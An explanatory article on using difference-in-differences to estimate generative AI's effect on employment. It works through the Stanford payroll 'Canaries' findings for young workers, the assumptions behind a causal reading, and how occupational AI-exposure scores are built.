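# Difference-in-differences estimates of generative AI's effect on employment

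## Comparing more and less exposed jobs before and after ChatGPT

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating an event's effect on a group of people, firms or places without running an experiment. A researcher measures how much the affected group changed between a date before the event and a date after it, then subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that tries to identify cause and effect from events the researcher did not control. Economists now use it to study whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has reduced employment.

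Textbook difference-in-differences needs a group that the event did not affect, called the control group or comparison group. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. The change in insurance coverage in the states that did not expand Medicaid serves as an estimate of how coverage would have changed in the other states without the expansion.

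OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the whole United States at once in November 2022, so researchers can't compare states that had it with states that didn't, and no experiment has compared an economy with AI to one without it.

A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how employment would have changed without generative AI. Using payroll records, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that by September 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. AI that writes code is an obvious possible cause, but interest rates had started rising in March 2022, and technology firms slowed their hiring after the pandemic. Either could have reduced employment of junior developers even without chatbots.

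ChatGPT became available to every occupation on the same day, so researchers compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Customer service representatives, for example, are more exposed than dishwashers because they work mostly with words. An exposure measure scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or assist, or by how much people actually use AI for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use ratings that the language model GPT-4 gave to the tasks in each job. They rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups, called exposure quintiles. Quintile 5, the most exposed, includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists. Quintile 4 includes lawyers, graphic designers and many managers. Registered nurses, lorry drivers and schoolteachers are in quintile 3, cashiers and electricians in quintile 2, and janitors,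 plumbers and dishwashers in quintile 1.

The exposure quintiles divide occupations, not workers, into fifths. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes a monthly update of the comparison, counts each occupation once, however many people work in it. By its figures, the most exposed quintile (quintile 5) held 38.3% of the sample's employment in November 2022, and the least exposed (quintile 1) held 6.4%. Quintile 5 was the largest of the five groups by a wide margin.

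The comparison group in this design is also exposed to generative AI, only less so. A plumber, for example, can ask ChatGPT to draft an invoice. Subtracting one group's change in employment from the other's removes any effect that generative AI had equally on all occupations, leaving only the part that differs between them. This method therefore cannot measure AI's effect on total employment.

### The arithmetic, by hand and by regression

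The August 2026 revision of the study has data through June 2026. In it Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Their headline concerns workers aged 22 to 25. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of that age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. With each group's starting employment set to 100, the comparison looks like this:

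| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintiles 4 and 5 (more exposed) | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Quintiles 1 to 3 (less exposed) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference | 0 | −21 | −21 |

Written out, the calculation is:

(exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before) = (89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21

That is a divergence of 21 percentage points, measured against employment in November 2022. The headline figure of 19% comes from the same numbers. If the exposed jobs had grown like the less exposed ones, they would have stood at 110 in June 2026 (November 2022 = 100). They stood at 89, which is 19% lower (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall is the kept-pace gap. The 21 and the 19 measure the same gap against different bases, so they are not separate findings.

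The subtraction can be done by hand, but researchers run a regression because it gives them standard errors and lets them add controls. Roth and colleagues show that with two groups and two dates, the regression coefficient equals the result of the subtraction. The regression includes fixed effects, which are a separate constant for each unit and a constant for each date that all units share. In the table, each group's constant is its starting level of 100, and the constant for June 2026 is +10, the comparison group's growth. For the exposed group, these add up to 110, but its actual level is 89, so the coefficient on being exposed after November 2022 is −21.

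The same logic applies with hundreds of occupations. Occupation fixed effects absorb permanent differences between occupations, such as employing few young people, and month fixed effects absorb shocks that affect all occupations equally, such as a recession. Adding a fixed effect for each firm in each month limits the comparison to more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a firm's bad year isn't mistaken for an effect of AI.

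Comparing two dates also doesn't show when a gap opened. To find that out, researchers use an event study, in which they estimate the difference separately for every month, always against the same reference month, and plot the results as a line. If the groups were moving together before the event, the line stays near zero until then. In the August 2026 revision, the line for workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5, measured against quintile 1 alone, falls to about 18 points below zero by mid-2026. This figure differs from 21 because both the groups and the set of firms differ. The line also moves a good deal before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, which is a problem for any causal reading.

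In their February 2026 note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that once they add a fixed effect for every firm in every month, the employment decline for the most exposed young workers becomes notable only in 2024. They attribute the earlier declines at least partly to something other than AI.

### How many jobs the gap amounts to

The number of young people in exposed occupations fell by 11%. The 19% estimate is larger because it also counts employment growth elsewhere that the exposed occupations did not share.

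Employment changed much less in broader groups. Over the period, it rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% among workers of all ages in quintile 5. Among all workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 1.9%. This small decline is consistent with the 19% figure because gains in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in more exposed ones. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 had jobs in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 in the other three. An 11% fall in the first group removes about 6 jobs, and a 10% rise in the second adds about 4, leaving 98.

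If exposed jobs had kept pace with less exposed ones, they would have grown from 57 to 63 for every 100 young workers. They instead fell to 51, a shortfall of about 12. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that young workers held 7.4% of the sample's jobs in November 2022, so the shortfall is roughly 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. That would hardly show in total employment, even if AI caused all of it.

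Exposed employment can also fall behind less exposed employment without any net loss of jobs. Suppose youth employment stays at 100, but five people who would have started as receptionists or junior accountants take jobs in warehouses or care homes instead. Exposed employment falls from 57 to 52 and less exposed employment rises from 43 to 48, which leaves exposed employment 18% below where it would be had it kept pace. In the actual sample, youth employment did slip while total employment grew, but the example shows how a shift of a few workers can open a large gap. Each worker who moves counts twice, as a loss in the exposed group and as growth in the comparison group.

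The headcounts also cover different people at the two dates. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 was 26 or 27 by June 2026 and had left the age band. Nearly everyone in the later count is a newer entrant, so the comparison mostly tracks how many entrants firms hired to replace those who had grown older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues confirm this with data on hires and departures. Young workers left their employers at a lower rate than before in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed ones, so the divergence came from hiring. Most of the people behind the 19% were never hired into those jobs, so "displaced" is the wrong word for them.

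The firms in the payroll sample grew by 6.3%, against 3.1% for American payrolls as a whole, perhaps because the sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and surviving firms tend to grow faster. If this raises employment in more and less exposed jobs by the same proportion, the effect cancels when one is divided by the other. A difference between exposed jobs in the sample and exposed jobs elsewhere would not cancel.

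The comparison by age is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' stronger evidence. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%, within the range for less exposed jobs, and they find no gap among experienced workers comparable to the one among the young. A shock to a whole occupation, such as a collapse in demand for accounting, should hurt workers of every age. One objection is that a general hiring freeze also hurts entrants first, with or without AI, and that young people heading for exposed jobs depend more on hiring because more of them enter the labour market at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting the same divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where hiring rates differ less by exposure.

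In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results descriptive patterns and not causal estimates. They note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence came before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The label is right because AI enters the calculation only through the ranking of occupations, and a ranking by education would put many of the same jobs near the top. No occupation in quintile 1 has more than 35% of workers with a college degree.

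### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The study's headline estimate rose from 13% to 16% to 19% across versions, but the measure changed along the way, so the three figures do not form a single series.

In the August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, using data through July 2025. The November 2025 version, with data through September, raised this to 16%. Both estimates compare the most exposed jobs with quintile 1, using a regression with fixed effects for every firm in every month. The 19% is the raw kept-pace gap from the table above, which compares two quintiles with three and does not adjust for what happened to individual firms.

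The simpler measure needs fewer modelling choices, but researchers still have to pick the exposure measure and decide that quintile 4 belongs with the exposed group and quintile 3 with the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore overstate its advantage when they justify the switch by saying that the simpler measure needs no modelling choices.

The headline gap rose six points, from 13% to 19%, partly because the method changed. In the data through July 2025, the regression gave a gap of 13% and the raw measure gave 15%, so the change of method accounts for about two points. The other points, about four, come from a further eleven months of divergence, which widened the raw gap to 19% in the data through June 2026.

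Over the year between the first version and the August 2026 revision, the raw gap widened, but the evidence that it persists within firms became weaker for the jobs that AI should affect most. An appendix to the revision reruns the firm-level regression on data through June 2026 with the first version's sample rules. The estimated decline for quintile 5, the most exposed jobs, is smaller than in the first version, at about 5%, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated decline for quintile 4 is about 12%. With looser sample rules, the two declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant. The revision also uses an improved table for matching ADP's occupation codes to outside data such as the exposure measures, and it fills in missing occupation codes. According to the paper, the within-firm estimates are the most sensitive to these changes.

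## What the comparison assumes

Subtracting one group's growth from another's takes no assumptions. Reading the result as an effect of AI takes several. Economists state them in terms of potential outcomes, meaning the employment an occupation would have had under each possible amount of exposure, including amounts it never had. Call November 2022 date 1 and June 2026 date 2. The notation is then:

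- D is an occupation's exposure score.
- Y₁ is its employment at date 1, in logarithms, so that differences read roughly as percentages.
- Y₂(d) is the employment it would have had at date 2 if its exposure had been d. Y₂(0) is its employment in a world without generative AI.
- E[ · | D = d] is the average over all occupations whose exposure is d.

Researchers use other occupations to infer Y₂(0), the number of translators who would have had jobs in June 2026 without generative AI, because employment data record only how many actually had jobs.

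Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, write out a common form of the regression:

y_ot = α_o + δ_t + β(D_o × Post_t) + ε_ot

Here y_ot is the outcome for occupation o in month t, α_o and δ_t are the occupation and month fixed effects, and ε_ot is the unexplained remainder. Post_t is 0 through November 2022 and 1 from December 2022, so the term in brackets equals the occupation's exposure score after ChatGPT's release and zero before it. Studies report the coefficient β.

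Suppose there were only two kinds of occupation, exposed (D = 1) and unexposed (D = 0). With two dates, β would be the sum of two parts:

β = E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | D = 1] + {E[Y₂(0) − Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁ | D = 0]}

The first part is the average effect of AI on the exposed occupations. The part in braces is the difference in growth between the two groups that would have occurred without AI. β equals the average effect only if the part in braces is zero.

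### Parallel trends

The parallel trends assumption is that the part in braces is zero. It allows exposed occupations to be larger, better paid or more urban than the others, as long as employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

If American firms were already moving call-centre work abroad, employment of customer service representatives might have grown 5 percentage points less than employment of plumbers even without chatbots. β would then include those 5 points. Higher interest rates or changes in remote work could have a similar effect. Employment in more and less exposed occupations diverged and then converged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

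The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. If an exposed occupation grows from 200 to 210 workers and a less exposed one from 100 to 110, their trends are parallel in headcount because both gain ten jobs. But the first grew by 5% and the second by 10%, so a researcher using logarithms would find a gap of about 5 points. Trends can be parallel in both units only if the groups start at the same size or neither changes in size, so the choice of unit is part of the assumption.

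The assumption also has to hold for all 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. Any other shock in that period that hurts office work more than manual work violates it.

### Firms that act before they use AI

The equation for β also requires that AI had not yet affected employment at date 1, which is called the no-anticipation assumption. This assumption is fairly safe for comparisons between occupations with a November 2022 baseline, because few employers could have planned their hiring around a product that did not exist yet. Software is a partial exception, since GitHub had been selling its coding assistant Copilot since June 2022.

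Anticipation is a bigger problem when a researcher dates the event by each firm's own adoption of AI. For example, a hypothetical firm with 100 junior staff might stop replacing those who leave because it plans to buy an AI system. If it has 95 junior staff when the system arrives and 90 a year later, a researcher who uses the month before the purchase as the baseline measures a loss of 5 and misses the earlier loss of 5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the unsolved problems of studies that compare adopting firms with others.

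Expectations also affect the occupation comparison after November 2022, but there they change what β means rather than bias it. If a firm froze junior hiring in 2023 because it expected AI to do the work soon, the jobs it did not fill count towards β as a response to AI. Hartley and colleagues note that firms report expecting AI to reduce headcount, and that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and others have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs since 2025. In the same study's survey of about 25,100 American workers, the average respondent put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. If young people avoid accounting for that reason, employment of young accountants falls even if AI does none of their work. β is therefore at best the effect of AI's arrival, including what people believe about it, and the effects of those beliefs could reverse if the beliefs change.

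### Exposure scores that respond to the labour market

The exposure score must not respond to changes in employment after 2022. Capability-based measures mostly meet this condition because they start from written descriptions of an occupation's tasks, but usage-based measures may not. For example, if demand for advertising copy falls for reasons unrelated to AI, agencies might tell their remaining copywriters to get through the work with chatbots. Copywriters' usage score would then rise because their employment fell, and a researcher who regressed employment on usage would wrongly attribute the job losses to AI.

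Hartley and colleagues compared a capability-based measure of exposure with a usage-based one, using American job postings from February 2021 to February 2025. They converted each exposure score into a predicted share of workers using AI. With the capability-based measure, a ten-percentage-point increase in predicted adoption was associated with a 2.7% relative decline in postings (standard error 2.7), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the other measure, built largely from records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the decline was 11% and statistically significant at the 1% level. The researchers distrust the larger figure because firms under pressure to cut labour costs may be the ones that push their staff to use AI. That suspicion is reasonable, but the two estimates would also differ if usage records were better at identifying where AI has taken over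 work.

A score that predates the event can still be a poor basis for a causal claim. Jobs that consist mostly of handling text differ from manual jobs in education, pay, industry and the ease of working from home, and any of these could affect hiring after 2022. A score based on task content could therefore be related to later changes in an occupation's labour market, although Hartley and colleagues argue that it should not be. Fixing the score in advance rules out only reverse causation, so the causal claim still depends on parallel trends.

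### One date for a technology that kept improving

Post_t switches from 0 to 1 once and stays there, which suits a law that comes into force on one day. But generative AI got much better after the date of the switch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering benchmark on which AI performance rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Use also spread gradually. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose sharply to about 30% by the end of the first quarter of 2025, and was in the mid-to-high thirties later that year.

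With a single Post_t, β averages the effect over all the months in the data after ChatGPT's release. If AI had no effect for 24 months and then lowered exposed employment by 10 points for the next 12, the regression would give −3.3, which is not the effect in any month. A study that ended after two years would give zero. The null result for job postings comes from data that stop in February 2025, in the same quarter in which adoption at work rose sharply. It therefore covers the early, weaker period of the technology and has little bearing on what followed.

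An event study or a long difference avoids the averaging because each estimate is for a particular date. With either method, though, an occupation's true exposure in 2026 may still differ from its score. An occupation whose work consists of long projects may have had little exposure to the chatbots of 2022 but a lot to the agents of 2026.

Methods for treatments that change in amount over time do not fit this case well. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes one by de Chaisemartin and co-authors for units that already have different amounts of treatment at the first date. It requires a sizeable number of units whose treatment stays the same, but generative AI improved for every occupation at once.

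### Comparing different amounts of exposure

The discussion so far has assumed a comparison group with no exposure, but the real one has some. In *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021, revised several times since), Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna work out what such a comparison identifies. They call the amount of treatment the dose and distinguish two kinds of effect, which coincide when treatment is all or nothing. The level effect is the difference between having dose d and having none. The causal response is the effect of a small increase in the dose.

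Under ordinary parallel trends, comparing occupations at dose d with occupations at dose zero gives the level effect of d on the occupations that have it. Comparing a high dose h with a low dose l gives something less useful:

difference in growth = (effect of h rather than l on the high-dose occupations) + (effect of l on the high-dose occupations − effect of l on the low-dose occupations)

The first bracket is the causal effect of more exposure. The second is a bias, which is zero only if both groups would have responded in the same way to the low dose. Nobody observes translators at the exposure level of paralegals, so the bias cannot be measured from the data.

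In an example with invented numbers, employment in each of three occupations would have grown by 10% without AI, so parallel trends holds exactly.

| Occupation | Exposure | Growth without AI | Actual growth | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Paralegals | 0.5 | +10 | +8 | −2 |
| Translators | 1 | +10 | −10 | −20 |

Employment grew 18 points less for translators, whose exposure is 1, than for paralegals, whose exposure is 0.5. This gap measures the effect of raising translators' exposure from 0.5 to 1 only if both occupations would lose the same share of employment at an exposure of 0.5. Suppose instead that translation is easy to automate even with modest AI, so that translators would have lost 12 points at 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 1 then reduced their employment by only 8 more points. The other 10 points of the gap arise because translators lose more than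 paralegals at the same exposure.

The comparison can also understate the loss. Suppose modest AI exposure made translation cheaper and brought in enough new customers to raise translators' employment by 4 points. Going from 0.5 to 1 then lowered their employment by 24 points, but the comparison with paralegals gives only 18.

Researchers need strong parallel trends to interpret differences between doses as effects of the dose. Under this assumption, as Callaway and colleagues define it, each dose group's actual growth equals the average growth that all treated units would have had at that dose. In the example, paralegals' growth would have to equal the average growth that paralegals and translators would have had at an exposure of 0.5. It does not, because the effect at that exposure is −2 for paralegals but averages −7 across the two occupations (the mean of −2 and −12).

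Callaway and colleagues call the extra term selection bias, and add that "heterogeneity bias" may be a better name when the dose measures exposure, as it does here. Translators did not choose to be exposed to AI, but the features that make an occupation exposed can also determine how many jobs the exposure eliminates.

There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that an occupation one standard deviation higher on the hand-over measure had employment growth about 10 points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, with overall usage and collaborative use held constant. More collaborative use had no significant association with growth in that age group. The occupations with the highest hand-over shares also account for far more use, averaging 0.73% of Claude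 conversations each, compared with 0.05% for the lowest group. So occupations with a lot of AI use also tend to have the kind of use associated with lower employment growth among young workers, and a ranking by usage mixes the amount of AI use with its type. These correlations cannot prove that strong parallel trends fails, but they make it hard to assume that it holds.

Every occupation was at dose zero before ChatGPT, so flat trends before 2022 cannot show how different occupations respond to the same dose. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that their regression requires strong parallel trends, but the agreement in layoff rates they report for the period before ChatGPT supports only ordinary parallel trends.

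If AI had no effect on quintile 1, researchers can interpret the gap between quintiles 5 and 1 as AI's effect on quintile 5 by assuming only ordinary parallel trends. They need the strong version to estimate what would happen if an occupation became more exposed, for example when they use today's relationship between exposure and employment to forecast how better models will affect nurses.

### How one coefficient weights the occupations

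Even if the strong parallel trends assumption holds, a single β is an unusual average. With two dates, the coefficient from a regression with occupation and month fixed effects equals the covariance between employment growth and exposure, divided by the variance of exposure. Callaway and colleagues show that this puts positive weight on units with above-average exposure and negative weight on those below average, in proportion to their distance from the average. In effect, occupations with above-average exposure become the treated group and the rest become the comparison group, even if AI has affected both.

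In the invented example the average exposure is 0.5. Translators get a weight of +1, roofers −1 and paralegals 0, so β = −10 − 10 = −20. Paralegals grew by 8%, but β would be the same if they had grown by 80%. If the sample also includes dishwashers, who have an exposure of 0 and grew by 10% like roofers, the average exposure falls to 0.375 and paralegals get a small positive weight. β then becomes about −18.5, even though AI's effect on each occupation has not changed.

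Callaway and colleagues found a much larger shift in real data when they re-examined Acemoglu and Finkelstein's study of American hospitals. In 1983 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs, which affected hospitals with many Medicare patients most. Dropping the roughly 15% of hospitals that the change did not affect reduced the regression coefficient by 78%, although the other hospitals' responses stayed the same. A more flexible estimate showed large responses to small doses and slightly negative responses over most of the range, a pattern that a single slope cannot show.

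The units of β are also arbitrary. In the postings regression, Hartley and colleagues report −0.090 per unit of the exposure score and −0.266 per unit of predicted adoption. These are the same result, with the same statistical significance, because predicted adoption is just the exposure score on a different scale. Comparing coefficients across studies that use different exposure measures is therefore meaningless unless they refer to the same change in exposure, such as the move from the least to the most exposed quintile.

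Callaway and colleagues recommend estimating each dose separately when there are only a few, or fitting a flexible curve when there are many. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate each quintile separately. Among workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with data back to 2018, employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 was 3.9 points higher in quintile 2 than in quintile 1. It was lower than in quintile 1 by 1.3 points in quintile 3, 14.5 in quintile 4 and 17.9 in quintile 5. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. A straight line through these estimates falls by about 5 points per quintile, but the estimates are close to flat up to quintile 3 and then drop by 13 points in quintile 4. Reporting only the slope would understate that drop and suggest a decline in quintiles 2 and 3 that the estimates don't support.

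Separate estimates for each quintile solve the weighting problem but not the bias from occupations that respond differently to the same exposure.

### Workers who move between the groups

Writing employment as Y₂(d) also assumes that an occupation's employment depends only on that occupation's own exposure. Econometricians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or no spillovers. It fails if AI keeps people out of one occupation and they take jobs in another, or if AI changes wages or customers' spending in ways that affect the comparison group.

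In another invented example, the exposed and comparison groups start with 100 jobs each. AI reduces the need for workers in the exposed group, and ten of them move to the comparison group. Employment falls to 90 in the first group and rises to 110 in the second. The kept-pace gap is 1 − 90/110, or 18%, even though total employment is still 200. The table compares this case with two other invented ones.

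| What happens | Exposed jobs | Comparison jobs | Kept-pace gap | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers move to the comparison group | 90 | 110 | 18% | 200 |
| Ten workers leave employment | 90 | 100 | 10% | 190 |
| AI removes 20 exposed jobs and 10 comparison jobs | 80 | 90 | 11% | 170 |

The gap is largest in the case with no net job loss. The last case has three times the losses of the second but almost the same gap.

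Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure quintiles. This is evidence against the simplest kind of spillover, in which receptionists lose their jobs and become warehouse workers. It is weaker evidence against spillover through hiring, which matters most for their result because the gap they found among young workers came from reduced hiring. A school leaver who starts in a warehouse but would otherwise have become a receptionist is not counted as switching.

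Comparing jobs within a firm does not remove the problem and can add to it. A company that saves money on bookkeepers may spend it on delivery drivers, who are in the comparison group. If AI makes the whole company more productive and it hires 5% more people in every job, the firm-month fixed effect absorbs the increase.

### From a relative effect to an economy-wide one

The design estimates only AI's effect on more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The month fixed effects absorb AI's effect on the less exposed occupations, along with the business cycle and everything else that affected all occupations, and no regression on these data can separate them.

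The payroll figures are consistent with a wide range of effects on total youth employment. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, there were about 12 fewer in exposed jobs by June 2026 than if those jobs had kept pace with less exposed ones. The total loss is 12 jobs only if AI had no effect on less exposed occupations. If AI only moved young people from exposed to less exposed jobs, total youth employment would have been 98 without it too, with 56 in exposed jobs and 42 in the rest, rather than the actual figures of about 51 and 47. AI would then have moved about 5 people without reducing total employment. Both readings assume parallel trends and produce the same 19% gap. The loss exceeds 12 if AI also reduced less exposed employment.

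Choosing between these readings requires either a model or different data. A model has to specify how easily workers change occupation, how wages respond when they do, and how much more customers buy when AI makes a service cheaper. Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, build one in which workers accumulate several kinds of skill, choose occupations based on what they are relatively good at, and face wages that adjust across the whole economy. A researcher could fit such a model to the measured gap and use it to estimate total employment. The estimate would depend on the model's assumptions about switching occupations and demand, which the researcher could not test with the gap alone.

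The most direct way to address this with data is to use records that follow individuals over time. These could show whether young people who would once have entered exposed occupations are in other jobs, still studying or out of work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish administrative records of this kind to surveys of chatbot use. Another option is to compare whole local labour markets with different mixes of occupations. Someone who moves from an office to a warehouse in the same city then stays within one unit and is no longer counted twice. But this comparison is also relative, so it misses any effect of AI that is common to all cities.

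Total employment grew in the payroll sample, which rules out a collapse but does not show how much it would have grown without AI. In October 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) judged that AI's overall impact on employment was probably small, citing several studies that had found at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs, along with the Danish results. That judgement is plausible, but applying those findings to the whole economy requires assuming that AI also had little effect on the jobs the studies used for comparison.

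## Measuring how exposed an occupation is to AI

Researchers usually take their exposure scores from other published studies, and the choice of score determines which occupations form the exposed group and which form the comparison group. Capability-based measures use judgements of what AI could do, while usage-based measures use records of what people use an AI product for. Nearly all of these measures rely on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks, activities and abilities involved in about a thousand American occupations.

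### Rating tasks one by one

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings behind the exposure quintiles of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. For each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks, the question was whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without the recipient of the work noticing or caring about any difference in quality. Each task gets one of three labels:

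- **E0:** a model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1:** a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- **E2:** the chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of the model could.

An occupation's scores follow from its labels. α is the weighted share of its tasks with label E1, ζ is the share with E1 or E2, and β = E1 + 0.5 × E2 lies halfway between them. O\*NET divides tasks into core and supplemental ones, and core tasks get twice the weight. Here is an invented task list for a receptionist:

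| Task | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | E1 | 2 |
| Book appointments | E2 | 2 |
| Update customer records | E2 | 2 |
| Greet visitors | E0 | 2 |
| Sort the post | E0 | 1 |
| Tidy the waiting room | E0 | 1 |

The task weights add up to 10. The E1 task has a weight of 2 and the E2 tasks have a combined weight of 4, so α = 0.2, β = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and ζ = 0.6. A β of 0.4 does not mean that AI could replace 40% of receptionists or save 40% of their hours.

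The 0.5 weight on E2 tasks is a convention, which Eloundou and colleagues chose because those tasks need further investment before anyone saves time. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recomputed the GPT-4 scores with other weights. With a weight of 0, 5.5 million Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5. The number rises to 36.2 million with a weight of 0.5 and 74.1 million with a weight of 1. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle what the weight should be. That is too strong for a study of past employment, because whether the software for a task had reached workplaces by a given date is a factual question, even if O\*NET does not record the answer.

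Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Eloundou and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human annotators apply the rubric, and under the β scoring the two agreed on 65.6% of labels. Their averages across occupations are close (0.34 for GPT-4 and 0.30 for the humans), but their scores for a single occupation can differ widely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) points out that medical transcriptionists have a β of 0.87 from GPT-4 and 0.23 from the human annotators. Neither set of labels is ground truth, since the annotators mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and GPT-4's labels shifted with the wording of the prompt. Yin, Vu and Persico also found substantial differences between models, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*. A study that uses "the Eloundou measure" therefore has to state which rater and which of the three scores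 it used.

### Abilities, machine learning and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start from abilities instead of tasks. Their AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to the 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers judged how closely each application i relates to each ability j, which gives a score x_ij. An ability's exposure is the sum over the applications:

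A_j = Σ_i w_i x_ij

An occupation's index is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in occupation k:

AIOE_k = Σ_j A_j L_jk I_jk ÷ Σ_j L_jk I_jk

Suppose a job needed only two abilities: oral comprehension, with an exposure of 0.9 and a weight (L × I) of 20, and arm-hand steadiness, with an exposure of 0.1 and a weight of 5. Its index would be (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.74.

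The original index sets every w_i to 1. The language variant, made for ChatGPT, keeps the 1 for language modelling and sets the other nine to 0. The two versions have a correlation of 0.979, but their top occupations differ. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank highest in the original. Telemarketers rank first in the language variant, and 14 of its top 20 occupations are college and university teachers. Switching versions would hardly affect a study that sorts occupations into quintiles, but it would change which workers count as exposed in a study that singles out the top 20 occupations.

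Under this index, exposure means that a job draws on abilities related to what AI does. The index doesn't measure whether AI would save time on particular tasks, so most jobs that consist of reading, talking and reasoning, including a judge's, score high.

Two older measures also appear in robustness checks, and *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes how both work. One is suitability for machine learning, from Brynjolfsson and others in 2018. The researchers take crowd-sourced ratings of whether machine learning could perform each task and average them over the occupation, using O\*NET's importance weights. Across the 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues compared, the scores run only from 2.60 to 3.55, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so a small rating error can move an occupation from one quintile to another.

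Webb's 2020 measure uses AI patents, which Webb identified by keywords such as "neural network". Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from the patents' titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and tasks count as exposed if their O\*NET descriptions contain many of the same pairs. Patents have the advantage of describing inventions that somebody has made, but a pair of words carries little context. Both measures also date from before ChatGPT, and their highest-scoring occupations include engineering and low-skill manual jobs, so a researcher who uses them to study chatbots is mostly testing for the effects of an earlier kind of AI.

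### Conversations with chatbots

The Anthropic Economic Index is Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude. A classifier matches each anonymised conversation to the closest task description in O\*NET. Adding up the shares for an occupation's tasks gives its share of all conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide that share by the occupation's employment to measure usage relative to its size.

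The classifier uses the text of a conversation and has no information about the user's job. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, found a good deal of schoolwork among the conversations, including geometry problems. The classifier also assigns too many conversations to generic tasks. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, cite a finding that more than 15% of chats with OpenAI's chatbot fall under editing written materials, a task found only in occupations that employ 1.6% of workers.

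The index's division between handing over a task and working on it with Claude rests on five types of conversation. In "directive" conversations the user hands over the task, and in a "feedback loop" the user passes results such as error messages back until the thing works. These two make up the automation share. The augmentation share consists of validation, task iteration and learning. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) lists the shares for individual tasks. For statistical analysis of risk, they are:

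| Type of conversation | Share | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 17.12% | Automation |
| Feedback loop | 18.92% | Automation |
| Task iteration | 25.23% | Augmentation |
| Learning | 31.53% | Augmentation |
| Validation | 0% | Augmentation |
| Filtered out | 7.21% | Neither |

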